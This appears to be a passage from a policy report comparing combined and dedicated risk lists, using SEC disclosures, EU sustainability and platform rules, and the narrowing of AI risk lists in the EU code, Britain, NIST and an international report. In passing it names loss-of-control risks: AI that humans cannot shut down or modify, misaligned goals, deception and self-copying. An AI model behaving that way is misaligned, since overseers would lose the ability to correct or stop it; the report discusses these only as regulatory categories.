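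Later evidence is less favorable to risk disclosures. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that share, option and bond prices reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but much less from 2009 to 2014. The disclosures also became worse at predicting which companies would go bankrupt. Hope and colleagues' data end in 2011, so their average may hide part of this decline.

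Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from newly added warnings and, in the option and bond markets, also from dropped ones, rather than from warnings that companies repeated each year. It looks as though companies were adding warnings that weren't worth reading, since we would expect readers worn out by a growing list to respond less to old and new warnings alike. The study therefore supports the dilution claim less than the overall decline might suggest.

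Since 1997, the SEC has required a separate section on market risk, covering interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices, which allows a rough comparison with a dedicated list. Studies that Hope and colleagues cite found that the exposures companies reported there helped predict how their shares would respond when those rates and prices moved. The rule let companies leave out some positions, which made the numbers less useful. More importantly, market risk is easy to quantify, and a dedicated section on reputational damage might have been just as vague as the entry on the combined list.

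### Judges who prefer a longer list

Companies keep writing vague warnings, even if specific ones would help investors, partly to protect commercial secrets. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research gave less specific warnings, presumably to avoid informing competitors. AI developers also spend heavily on research, and for some dangers they have a better reason to be vague, because a detailed account of how a model could help with a weapon might itself be dangerous.

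Another reason is legal. Under a 1995 act, shareholders generally can't sue a company over a forecast that turns out wrong if it came with "meaningful" warnings. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the compulsory risk section may count as such a warning. Congress never defined "meaningful", though legislators made clear at the time that standard phrases wouldn't be enough.

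In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) studied which risk warnings judges accepted. In the paper's 2018 version, they describe reading more than 500 rulings from lawsuits over forecasts. Judges who found a company's warnings inadequate most often did so because the company had left out an important risk. One judge who ruled for Motorola noted approvingly that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording a higher court had already approved.

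Judges were 7.6 percent less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate when its risk section was in the longest quarter rather than the shortest, and 13.7 percent less likely when the wording was vaguer by a similar margin. SEC staff, who write to companies about poor disclosures, were also slightly less likely, by about half a percent, to object to wording that was standard in a company's industry. Cazier and colleagues caution that vague sections may have had other merits that the judges noticed.

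Companies copy wording that has survived a lawsuit, and judges then compare new warnings with what has become normal, which resembles the pattern Edelman described. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of clients' disclosures and the SEC's complaints, and uses it to estimate whether the SEC will send a client a letter.

This should worry people who see the legal protection that companies may get from following NIST's profile or the EU code as a benefit of combined AI lists. That protection gives companies a reason to take a list seriously, but if a court checks only whether a company mentioned a risk, the legally safest response is to mention everything. Whether the protection improves anyone's safety depends on what a company must show to receive it.

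### The SEC tries to shorten the lists

The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) began requiring companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, group them under headings, and add a summary if the risk section was longer than 15 pages. The SEC cited Beatty and colleagues' finding that risk sections had grown by more than 50 percent between 2006 and 2014, while other parts of the annual report had grown by about 10 percent.

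The lists kept growing. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024) tracks the risk sections of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, for the first four years after the change. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) adds a fifth year. The samples differ slightly from year to year.

| Annual reports | Average length of risk section |
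|---|---|
| Before the 2020 changes | 12.2 pages |
| First year after | 13.3 pages |
| Second and third years | 13.6 pages |
| Fourth year | 13.7 pages |
| Fifth year | 14.3 pages |

A few companies shortened their risk sections in response to the page limit. Deloitte's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* reports that 32 cut theirs from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer. But most of the largest companies were already under the limit, and those above it could keep every page and add a summary at the front. Many of these summaries just repeated the section's long captions. Deloitte's *Climate Risk Factors Soar at Largest Public Companies* (2023) reports that replacing "most significant" with "material" had no apparent effect on the number of risks listed.

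The headings haven't done much to show readers what matters, and the SEC's reforms never required companies to say which risk was the worst. By the fifth year, the average company listed 32 risks under five headings, and 75 of the 427 companies put at least 20 under a single heading. Before the change, the IRRC Institute (2016) reviewed 50 large companies and complained that their lists gave "little to help investors distinguish between the relative importance of each risk".

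Updating a risk list when circumstances change is a better sign that a company is paying attention. In April 2025, the US government announced sweeping tariffs, and companies were supposed to report any material change in their risks in the next quarter. Kingsley and Jaconi found that 333 of 427 companies reported none. Of the 94 that did, 81 mentioned trade. Some of the 333 may have been right, since many businesses have little exposure to trade policy and some annual reports could already have covered it. But a warning broad enough to cover any tariff would never need updating when tariffs change.

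The regime's record on neglected risks is a little more encouraging. Deloitte found that about a third of S&P 500 companies had added a separate climate entry by the second year after the reforms. The general list gave companies a place to disclose climate risk before the SEC had a dedicated rule on it. But investors and regulators were already pressing companies about climate, and the SEC had proposed a climate rule in 2022, so the list may have reflected that pressure without adding to it. Listing climate as a risk also doesn't commit a company to doing anything about it.

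Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, has suggested two changes that would each remove a reason for padding. One is to publish a common list of risks that apply to nearly every company, such as natural disasters, so that each firm could refer to it and write only about its own risks. The other is to protect companies from lawsuits for failing to mention well-known events that affect most businesses. The SEC appears not to have formally proposed either one. The large disclosure reform it proposed in November 2026 is about executives' and directors' pay, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains.

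### Sustainability reports

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 is closer to a combined AI list, because it covers harm to outsiders as well as to investors. Its reporting standards cover ten topics. Five are environmental (including climate and pollution), four concern people (such as employees and affected communities), and one is business conduct.

A company doesn't have to report on all ten topics in detail. It first screens them for what the EU calls double materiality. A topic passes if the company significantly affects people or the environment in that area, or if the topic could significantly affect the company's finances. Under the original standards, a company that judged climate immaterial had to explain why in detail, while a short explanation was optional for other topics. This gave climate a higher status than the other topics, like that of the four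 compulsory risks in the EU's AI code.

The screening lets a company concentrate on what matters, which is what critics of long lists want. But the company does the screening itself and can leave out inconvenient topics. In the first reports under the directive, nearly all companies treated climate, their own workforce and business conduct as material, while fewer treated affected communities that way. This pattern could reflect where the risks lie, but it could also arise if companies preferred topics on which they already had data.

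Outsiders have trouble checking the results. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Perfect agreement between two agencies would give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ratings would give 0. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. One agency can therefore rate a company as responsible while another rates it as mediocre.

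Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that 56 percent of the disagreement between ESG rating agencies came from measuring the same topic differently. One agency might judge a company's labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38 percent came from covering different topics. Only 6 percent came from differences in the weights agencies use to combine topics into one score, such as how much a tonne of carbon should count against an injured worker.

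Rating each category separately would not have solved this. The agencies agreed about as much on environmental scores as on overall ratings, and much less on governance scores, where the average correlation was 0.30. The study also found that an agency that thought well of a company in general tended to score it higher on individual topics, so a good record on one subject may have made a poor record on another harder to see. A combined rating may make this problem worse. Similarly, an AI auditor who has just seen excellent bias testing could score a company too generously on weapons risk.

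The EU has since cut back the regime. In December 2025, its institutions agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which exempted most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally covered. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, also proposed removing 61 percent of the compulsory data points. The European Commission had packaged these changes in an omnibus bill, a kind of legislation that helps small measures pass in Congress but in this case helped to remove duties.

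Bundling exposed every topic to attack to some extent. Business groups objected to the cost of the package, and companies that fell below the new size limits no longer had to report on climate, labour or any other topic under the directive. Topics with few critics of their own, such as the treatment of workers in supply chains, lost coverage too.

The American experience suggests that separating the topics wouldn't have protected them much. In March 2024, the SEC adopted a dedicated rule on climate disclosure. It suspended the rule a month later while opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending the rule in March 2025. The European topics are still covered by a legal requirement for the largest companies. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially since European politics has been friendlier to such rules, but they make it hard to argue that a dedicated list is safer.

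### Large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the nearest of the three to AI regulation, and EU legislators have themselves drawn the comparison. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include:

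- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The platforms must then reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish a report. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. So unlike the SEC's rule, the act is meant to change what companies do.

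The platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of organizations that monitor the law, reviewed them in 2025 and was disappointed. It found that platforms concentrated on harmful user posts and paid much less attention to risks from their own design, such as a recommendation system that keeps teenagers scrolling. Companies described the measures they had taken but gave little data showing that these worked.

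This resembles symbolic compliance, and it fits the multitask model too. A platform can count the posts it removes, but it can less easily measure how its design affects someone's mental health, and the remedy may cost it advertising revenue. However, assessments of risks to children and to public debate could both cover design only thinly, so the main division was between convenient and inconvenient causes of harm rather than between the listed risks. The review didn't compare the staff time spent on each risk, and it can't show whether a law about children alone would have produced better assessments.

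What the Commission has done with the law since then is mixed. Its first fine, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, did not concern the assessment of systemic risks at all. The Commission penalised X for the misleading design of its blue checkmark, the poor quality of its public record of advertisements, and obstacles it placed in the way of researchers who wanted data. These are narrow duties, and an official can check each one by looking at the service. (Two of them also help outsiders find out about the broader risks.)

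The broad duty has had some effect even without a fine. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing whether it might be addictive, particularly for children. TikTok withdrew the rewards within weeks and later made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. A regulator probably couldn't have acted so quickly under older consumer or health law. This is good evidence for the claim that long lists legitimize neglected risks, because the Commission acted on mental well-being even though it was one entry among many.

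The Commission has also challenged the quality of an assessment. In July 2025, it reached a preliminary view that the shopping platform Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace, and when officials bought products on the site, they found unsafe baby toys and electronics. An American judge might have accepted Temu's approach, but the Commission could reject it because those purchases gave it evidence of its own.

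The Commission has partly made up for the breadth of the list by publishing detailed guidelines on two of its entries, elections in 2024 and the protection of minors in 2025. Expectations for those two are now much more precise, while the entries without guidelines remain as vague as before. A combined law can thus be the legal basis for something like a series of dedicated documents.

### What makes box-ticking likely

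The American data don't support treating length as the main cause of vague risk sections, although it gets most of the blame. Among the industries that Hope and colleagues compared, mining companies wrote some of the longest risk sections and also some of the most specific. Retailers wrote much shorter sections, which were the least specific of all. A company can be as vague in 4,000 words as in 6,000. The SEC's attempt to control length also failed because it didn't remove the reason companies pad their lists.

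The case against unranked lists is stronger, although it rests mainly on readers' complaints. A list that gives equal space to a minor supplier problem and a possible collapse hides the more serious risk. None of these studies compared ranked lists with otherwise similar unranked ones. The European screening process shows that ranking also has a weakness when the company decides what comes last.

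The evidence is strongest against vague duties and weak checking, and each makes the other worse. If nobody has defined what counts as an adequate assessment, an inspector has no standard for judging the company's work and will tend to compare it with what other companies do.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel directly studied how inspections affect self-regulation in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They followed American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had publicly committed to find and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. Sites with a poor record were less likely to keep it, as were sites that had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps only to make the threat go away.

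Air pollution is easier to inspect than the behaviour of an AI model, so the effect may differ in size for AI companies. But the finding suggests that regulators should be wary of promises made to escape a penalty, and that a voluntary list works best on companies that somebody is already watching. NIST's profile does little to stop companies from complying only on paper, since nobody inspects those that adopt it and many of its actions have no measure of success. The EU code is better placed to prevent this because it supports a binding law, provided the regulator has enough staff to run or repeat some of the tests.

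Hope and colleagues told the students who checked their software that a disclosure is specific if it contains information that couldn't apply to another firm. This definition would also help with AI risk lists. Any developer could write "We assessed our model for CBRN risk" in its report. A specific disclosure would give the name of the test, the version of the model, the number of attempts and the result, and a regulator could use those details to run the test again.

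## Case histories: what happened when combined lists were narrowed

American companies' risk sections kept growing even after the SEC tried to shorten them, but some AI risk lists have become narrower. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the British government took bias out of its AI institute's remit, the drafters of the EU code made considering discrimination risks optional, the White House ordered cuts to NIST's framework, and an international scientific report narrowed its scope. If combining risks dilutes attention, the remaining risks should have received more or better work afterwards, and if it legitimizes neglected risks, the removed ones should have received less.

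### The EU code, draft by draft

The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and about 1,000 people and organizations took part in the consultations. The experts published three drafts before the final version.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory |
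| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of human oversight, manipulation, illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

Treating discrimination as a systemic risk became optional in the third draft of the code. It was still required in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where signatories would "commit to treating the following as systemic risks", and "large-scale, illegal discrimination" was one of the five listed. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date the change to the second draft, an easy mistake because that draft put other rights, such as privacy, in a separate list of additional risks.

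The drafters had narrowed the discrimination entry before it was moved. In the first draft it was large-scale discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. CDT Europe asked the drafters to broaden it, arguing that the words "large-scale" were unnecessary. The drafters kept those words, added "illegal", and excluded both intentional misuse and lawful free expression.

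The cut from six compulsory risks to four saved companies less work than it might seem. The drafters merged automated AI research (AI that speeds up the development of more AI) into loss of human oversight in December and kept it under loss of control in March. Only discrimination left the compulsory list, as Brundage and Ball had recommended in November.

### Why the drafters moved discrimination

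The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave a legal reason for narrowing its list, whereas Brundage and Ball had worried about attention. The draft focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced models. It called the removed risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The other laws were the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies' market power.

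The drafters acknowledged that many risk assessment methods bring "significant workload and costs" and encouraged companies to share evaluations and infrastructure. Sharing would make each assessment cheaper without removing any risk from the list.

The legal argument depends on the AI Act's two-part definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market because the models reach so many people or could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The drafters relied on the first part, since older and weaker models are also biased and discrimination therefore doesn't look specific to the most advanced ones. Their critics cited the mention of fundamental rights in the second part, along with an explanatory passage in the Act that names bias and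 discrimination.

The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act thought the drafters had confused the question of which models are powerful or widespread enough to need extra rules with the question of what harms the developers of those models must look for. On the lawmakers' reading, capability matters only for the first question, and a developer whose model qualifies must consider discrimination even if weaker models also discriminate. This reading is harder to defend than they suggested, because the definition applies the word "specific" to the risk and not to the model. But they were right that the drafters' reading gives the reference to fundamental rights little effect.

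CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also argued that discrimination could meet the drafters' own test. It cited research in which this kind of discrimination grew with capability, as larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The research covers only one form of prejudice, so it can't show that bias in general gets worse as models improve, but it's a good reason not to exclude discrimination as a category.

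### Do the other laws fill the gap?

If other laws already make developers deal with discrimination, moving it to the optional list costs little. CDT went through the laws that the drafters had named and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover finished products, and a product built on a powerful model isn't necessarily high-risk. If it is, its maker only has to manage risks that it can reduce through its own design or by giving users adequate technical information.
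- The GDPR applies to a model only if the model contains personal data, which regulators decide case by case.
- The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. A developer that runs neither has no such duty.
- The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

A small company might use a large developer's model to sort job applications. The company can check whether its product favours men over women, but it often can't retrain the model to fix the problem. Under the third draft, the developer had to document how it looked for bias in its training data but didn't have to share that information with the company. The duty would fall on the small company, which knows less about the model and has less control over it.

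The drafters still had a point, because some testing has to happen at the level of the product. A developer that tests its model for bias can't know which jobs the hiring company will advertise, who will apply or what score an applicant will need. CDT's objection is strongest for faults that come from the model and spread to every product built on it, and the other laws are a poor substitute in those cases.

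Moving discrimination to the optional list also removed the requirement that companies set a point at which they would stop. For each compulsory risk, the third draft required companies to define measurable levels of danger, including at least one they would consider unacceptable, and to say when they would halt development or release. They could skip the levels for optional risks. CDT thought this safeguard would have been "crucial" for fundamental rights.

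### How much companies had to do with it

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the change as a sign that the drafting process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They reported that someone at a workshop for civil society groups had said requirements needed to be reduced so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation. Torchio and Goodger add that, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, companies had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. They also say that the US administration tried to influence the code.

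Industry pressure probably played some part in narrowing the list, but companies didn't get everything they wanted. Euronews (2025) reported that two lobby groups, CCIA and DOT Europe, criticized the third draft for requiring outside risk assessments. DOT Europe pointed out that the AI Act doesn't require them. The drafters kept the requirement in the final code, with exceptions, even though outside assessments would arguably cost companies more than a set of bias tests. The drafters' reading of the law could have led them to narrow the list without any lobbying, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

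### The final code has a gate

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the final code, gives discrimination somewhat more weight than the third draft did. The March draft listed it as one of several risks "for potential consideration". The final version, from July, requires signatories to compile a list of possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment and sexual images of children.

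A signatory then decides which of these count as systemic risks by checking whether each one is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. A developer that regards bias as an old problem can therefore consider discrimination, find that it fails the first check and assess it no further.

If discrimination does pass, it gets nearly the same treatment as a weapons risk. The developer has to run state-of-the-art tests, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and usually bring in outside evaluators. The code's suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 working days. The main remaining difference is that the developer may judge discrimination by other criteria if measurable levels of danger don't suit it.

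The company therefore makes the important decision, which is whether the risk passes the screening. European sustainability reporting has the same weakness, because each company screens its own topics. The code gives some protection against arbitrary choices by requiring signatories to consider information about serious incidents and any relevant information sent by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

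The final code still distinguishes between systemic risks, because the four it names are exempt from the screening that others must pass. Torchio and Goodger are therefore wrong to welcome it for dropping that distinction. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) more accurately calls the result a compromise, and notes that the descriptions of the four hardly refer to fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation.

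The wording of the remaining risks improved as the list got shorter. In December, the drafters had defined loss of human oversight as "issues related to the inability to oversee and control" powerful autonomous AI. The final definition of loss of control describes "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is specific enough for a tester to use. This fits the dilution claim, but the drafters also had seven more months and several hundred written comments. The December entry on discrimination was also already fairly precise, because it relied on existing law to define what was illegal.

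### What company frameworks have covered since

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 AI companies that had published or announced safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these frameworks focus on CBRN, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Only a minority cover other subjects, such as "unlawful discrimination at scale" and child sexual exploitation.

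Several developers also expanded their frameworks in 2025, the year the EU settled its list. They added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) and AI that copies itself. These additions mostly fall under two of the code's compulsory entries, manipulation and loss of control.

The dates make it hard to credit the code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the code, used an OpenAI framework from April 2025 and an Anthropic one from May, both older than the final code. Meta's framework came four days after the final code, but Meta refused to sign the code. Google DeepMind's and xAI's came later in the summer and autumn. Companies could have been preparing for the code, since manipulation had been on its list from the first draft, or responding to better models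 and new research.

The small number of frameworks that cover discrimination is also only weak evidence that moving it to the optional list did harm. Companies designed these documents for extreme risks and would probably have left discrimination out anyway. Making it compulsory would have tested whether the code could get them to add it.

Published frameworks may also leave out some of the risk assessment that signatories do. Signatories send their detailed assessments to the AI Office. CSET explains that they have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. So the public might not know whether a signatory is assessing discrimination or ruled it out before the assessment.

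Only some signatories have to follow the code's rules on systemic risk. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code and one, xAI, that signed only the safety chapter. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies worldwide would have models advanced enough for the systemic risk rules to apply.

### Britain's institute drops bias

When the British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Early in 2024 the institute described bias tests that checked whether language models gave different career advice to people from different backgrounds. But the results it published that May for five leading models covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of the models' safeguards, with no separate section on bias.

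The institute therefore seems to have put most of its effort into severe risks while bias was still in its remit. It evidently didn't have to divide its time evenly across the combined remit. So dropping bias can't have freed many people for other work, and including it hadn't brought it much attention.

The institute adopted its new name and focus on security in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that both matched what the public expected of such a body.

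Kyle's department has other programmes on bias. By his account, the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who are developing ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. But neither is a team of government scientists with access to the leading models before release. The institute had that access and could have run bias tests alongside its other tests, though it had apparently made little use of the opportunity.

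Kyle's letter kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which AI systems already make easier, in the institute's remit alongside catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The institute also got a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Among present harms, the government kept those that are crimes committed by users and dropped the one that usually comes from the system itself.

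The letter also contains some evidence for the legitimation claim. Near the end, Kyle argued that Britain couldn't ignore dangers from "the models themselves", as opposed to people misusing them, and cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report. That report covered bias and privacy as well as loss of control. A minister used a combined document to give official standing to a catastrophic risk, in the same letter in which he took bias off his institute's list. People concerned about present harms might reasonably doubt that sharing the document helped them.

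It is unclear whether the narrower remit made the institute better at studying severe risks. By September 2025 it had 250 employees, and Torchio and Goodger held it up as a model for the EU. Two months earlier, the people who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter had praised it for hiring experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they attributed to high pay, fast recruitment and active headhunting. They didn't mention its remit, and the institute must have done much of that hiring before February, when bias was still on its list. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, which suggests that a shortage of staff was a bigger problem in Brussels than a lack of focus.

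### The White House edits NIST's framework

In the American case, unlike the British and European ones, nobody claimed that another body would take over the deleted subjects. The July 2025 order to cut misinformation, diversity and climate change from the 2023 framework appeared in a part of the White House's AI Action Plan about protecting free speech and keeping AI free of ideological bias. The order was not meant to shorten the framework or reduce the burden on companies.

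NIST could follow this instruction without removing its advice to look for bias. The 2023 framework lists the management of harmful bias among the features of a trustworthy system, and its main passage on diversity is about the mix of people who should take part in managing risk. Deleting that passage would still change who organizations involve, which could make some kinds of bias harder to spot.

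The effect would be much larger if NIST applied the same instruction to the 2024 profile, where information integrity is the most common tag. A company following the shortened profile would have less to read, but the CBRN actions would be as vague as before, because deleting advice about misinformation doesn't add a test for weapons risk.

It is hard to tell whether any of this changed companies' behaviour, because there is no official count of how many check for misinformation. A company that built its procedures on the 2023 text can also keep using that text whatever NIST publishes.

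Catastrophic misuse got attention outside the framework. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the July plan assigned the center to help evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including their potential to help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. That supports the idea that a dedicated body can address a catastrophic risk well. But the government could have assigned this work without changing the framework, just as NIST had earlier produced a separate draft on misuse alongside the combined profile.

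### The international report narrows its scope

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. It summarizes research for governments and is not binding. The January 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright, as well as on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate sections on the first four. It concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and is meant to complement broader efforts such as the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI.

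A scientific review has a better case for narrowing its list than a regulator does. Other researchers can still study bias, nobody loses a legal protection, and specialists can treat fewer subjects in more depth. The new edition also still covers some present harms, including scams, sexual deepfakes and effects on jobs.

But these reports affect what goes on other lists. When the EU drafters chose their compulsory risks in December 2024, they considered, among other things, whether major international documents recognized the risk. They named four such documents, including the interim version of this report. A place on one list could thus help a risk get onto another, which directly supports the legitimation claim.

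Critics of the third draft used the connection too. CDT pointed out that the AI Act requires codes to take account of international approaches, and used the 2025 edition's treatment of privacy and the environment to argue that the EU code had become an outlier. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues made the same argument about bias. Torchio and Goodger expect the EU to review its code by 2027. Anyone who wants discrimination added to the code's compulsory risks in that review can no longer cite the latest edition this way. They can still cite the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 adopted in 2023 and which covers bias, discrimination and privacy.

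The European and international cases aren't fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the international report and was one of the chairs who drafted the EU code. But his own priorities can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 edition he led, which has a section on bias, came out only two months before he and his colleagues presented the third draft of the code. Good evidence for a risk can be enough to include it in a review, but the drafters of a code also have to decide who should address the risk and whether the law allows them to require it.

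### Which risks lost, and why

| List | What lost its place | Present harms that stayed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Discrimination | Harmful manipulation | Other laws deal with it better |
| British institute | Bias and freedom of speech | Fraud, child sexual abuse | Focus on security, with other programmes for bias |
| NIST framework | Misinformation, diversity, climate change (ordered) | Harmful bias, privacy | Free speech and ideological neutrality |
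| International report | Separate sections on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright | Scams, sexual deepfakes, effects on jobs | Focus on the frontier, with broader work elsewhere |

No catastrophic risk lost its place in any of the four cases. This partly reflects the choice of cases, because catastrophic risks have been dropped from other lists. NIST, for example, removed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour from the final version of its 2024 profile.

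One largely non-political explanation for the pattern is that discrimination, privacy and copyright have their own laws and regulators, so an editor of a combined list can plausibly say that someone else will deal with them. Nobody could say that about loss of control in 2025. In the terms used earlier, *N*, the effort a risk gets when no list names it, is higher for discrimination than for loss of control, so removing discrimination seems less harmful. Removing it could still do more harm if listing it adds enough to that effort. For example, a developer not covered by any discrimination law might do nothing about bias in its model unless the code required it.

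The existence of other laws can't explain everything, however. The police already deal with fraud and child sexual abuse, yet the British government kept both. That explanation also doesn't fit the American order, because the people who wrote it objected to the subjects themselves.

Politics explains the timing better than length or poor design does. Four lists of quite different designs narrowed within about a year: a voluntary framework, a code backed by law, the remit of a public body and a scientific review. If length or poor design had been the main cause, it's hard to see why all four would have narrowed at once. Over the same period, a new American administration was attacking rules on diversity and misinformation, and European governments had become more worried about falling behind in AI. The British government said it was optimistic about AI's potential and that it had to manage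 the risks to seize the opportunity. In that climate, officials could defend work on weapons as national security, while some of them saw work on bias as a burden on business or a partisan cause.

A list's design did affect how far a risk fell. The EU drafters had a lower tier available, so discrimination stayed on the list and regained a little prominence four months later. The British institute had no such tier, and ministers removed bias from its remit in a single announcement. But a lower tier can also make a risk easier to demote, as it did for the EU drafters, who didn't have to defend deleting discrimination.

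The test for including a risk matters even more. NIST wanted evidence that a risk already existed, which made loss of control harder to include. The EU drafters wanted risks specific to the most advanced models, and discrimination had trouble meeting that test. Both tests sound neutral, and either would shorten a list. A drafter who applied both strictly might have almost nothing left, because the risks with the most evidence tend to be old, and those unique to new models have had little time to produce evidence.

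None of the four cases shows that the risks kept on a list received more staff time because others were removed. The EU code comes closest, with its clearer definition of loss of control, but the extra months of drafting could also explain that improvement. A test would need figures for how many people an organization assigned to each risk before and after the list was narrowed. The AI Office could collect these figures from the code's signatories, which must already give their evaluation teams adequate staff and budgets.

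## Legal record: which listed risks have gained legal force

Removing a risk from a list matters little if the listing never had legal force. If combined lists do provide a legal basis for enforcement against present harms, there should be duties, investigations or rulings that depended on a list. The same test applies to catastrophic risks, although people who defend listing them usually talk more about recognition than about courts.

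### How a list gains force

There are four main routes from a list to a legal consequence:

- Direct duty: a legislature requires companies to deal with a risk and gives an authority the power to punish those that don't. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is an example.
- Accepted code: a company follows a code to show that it is meeting a duty. Without the duty, the code has little force.
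- Defence: a company accused of breaking a law avoids liability by showing that it followed a framework. This encourages the listed work only if the company fears the accusation.
- Procurement: a government makes certain practices a condition of buying or using AI. In March 2024, the White House budget office told federal agencies to check AI that affects people's rights for discrimination. The version that replaced these instructions in April 2025 kept testing and impact assessments but dropped the separate duties on discrimination.

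The EU code has less legal weight than the "presumption of compliance" that Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors described. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, but companies can still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, carry the presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the parliament's research service.

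### One statute, different dates

The AI Act now covers both biased hiring software and loss of control over advanced models. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

This resembles how smaller measures pass in Congress as part of an omnibus bill. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models in November 2023, so a separate law on them might well have failed. But the rest of the act was close to agreement by then, which gave governments that wanted it a reason to accept the new chapter. This is fairly good evidence for the legitimation claim, though nobody can know how a separate law would have fared.

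The package remained intact through the final vote, but in July 2026 the EU amended the act to give companies more time on some duties.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
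| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original act | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | August 2027 | August 2028 |

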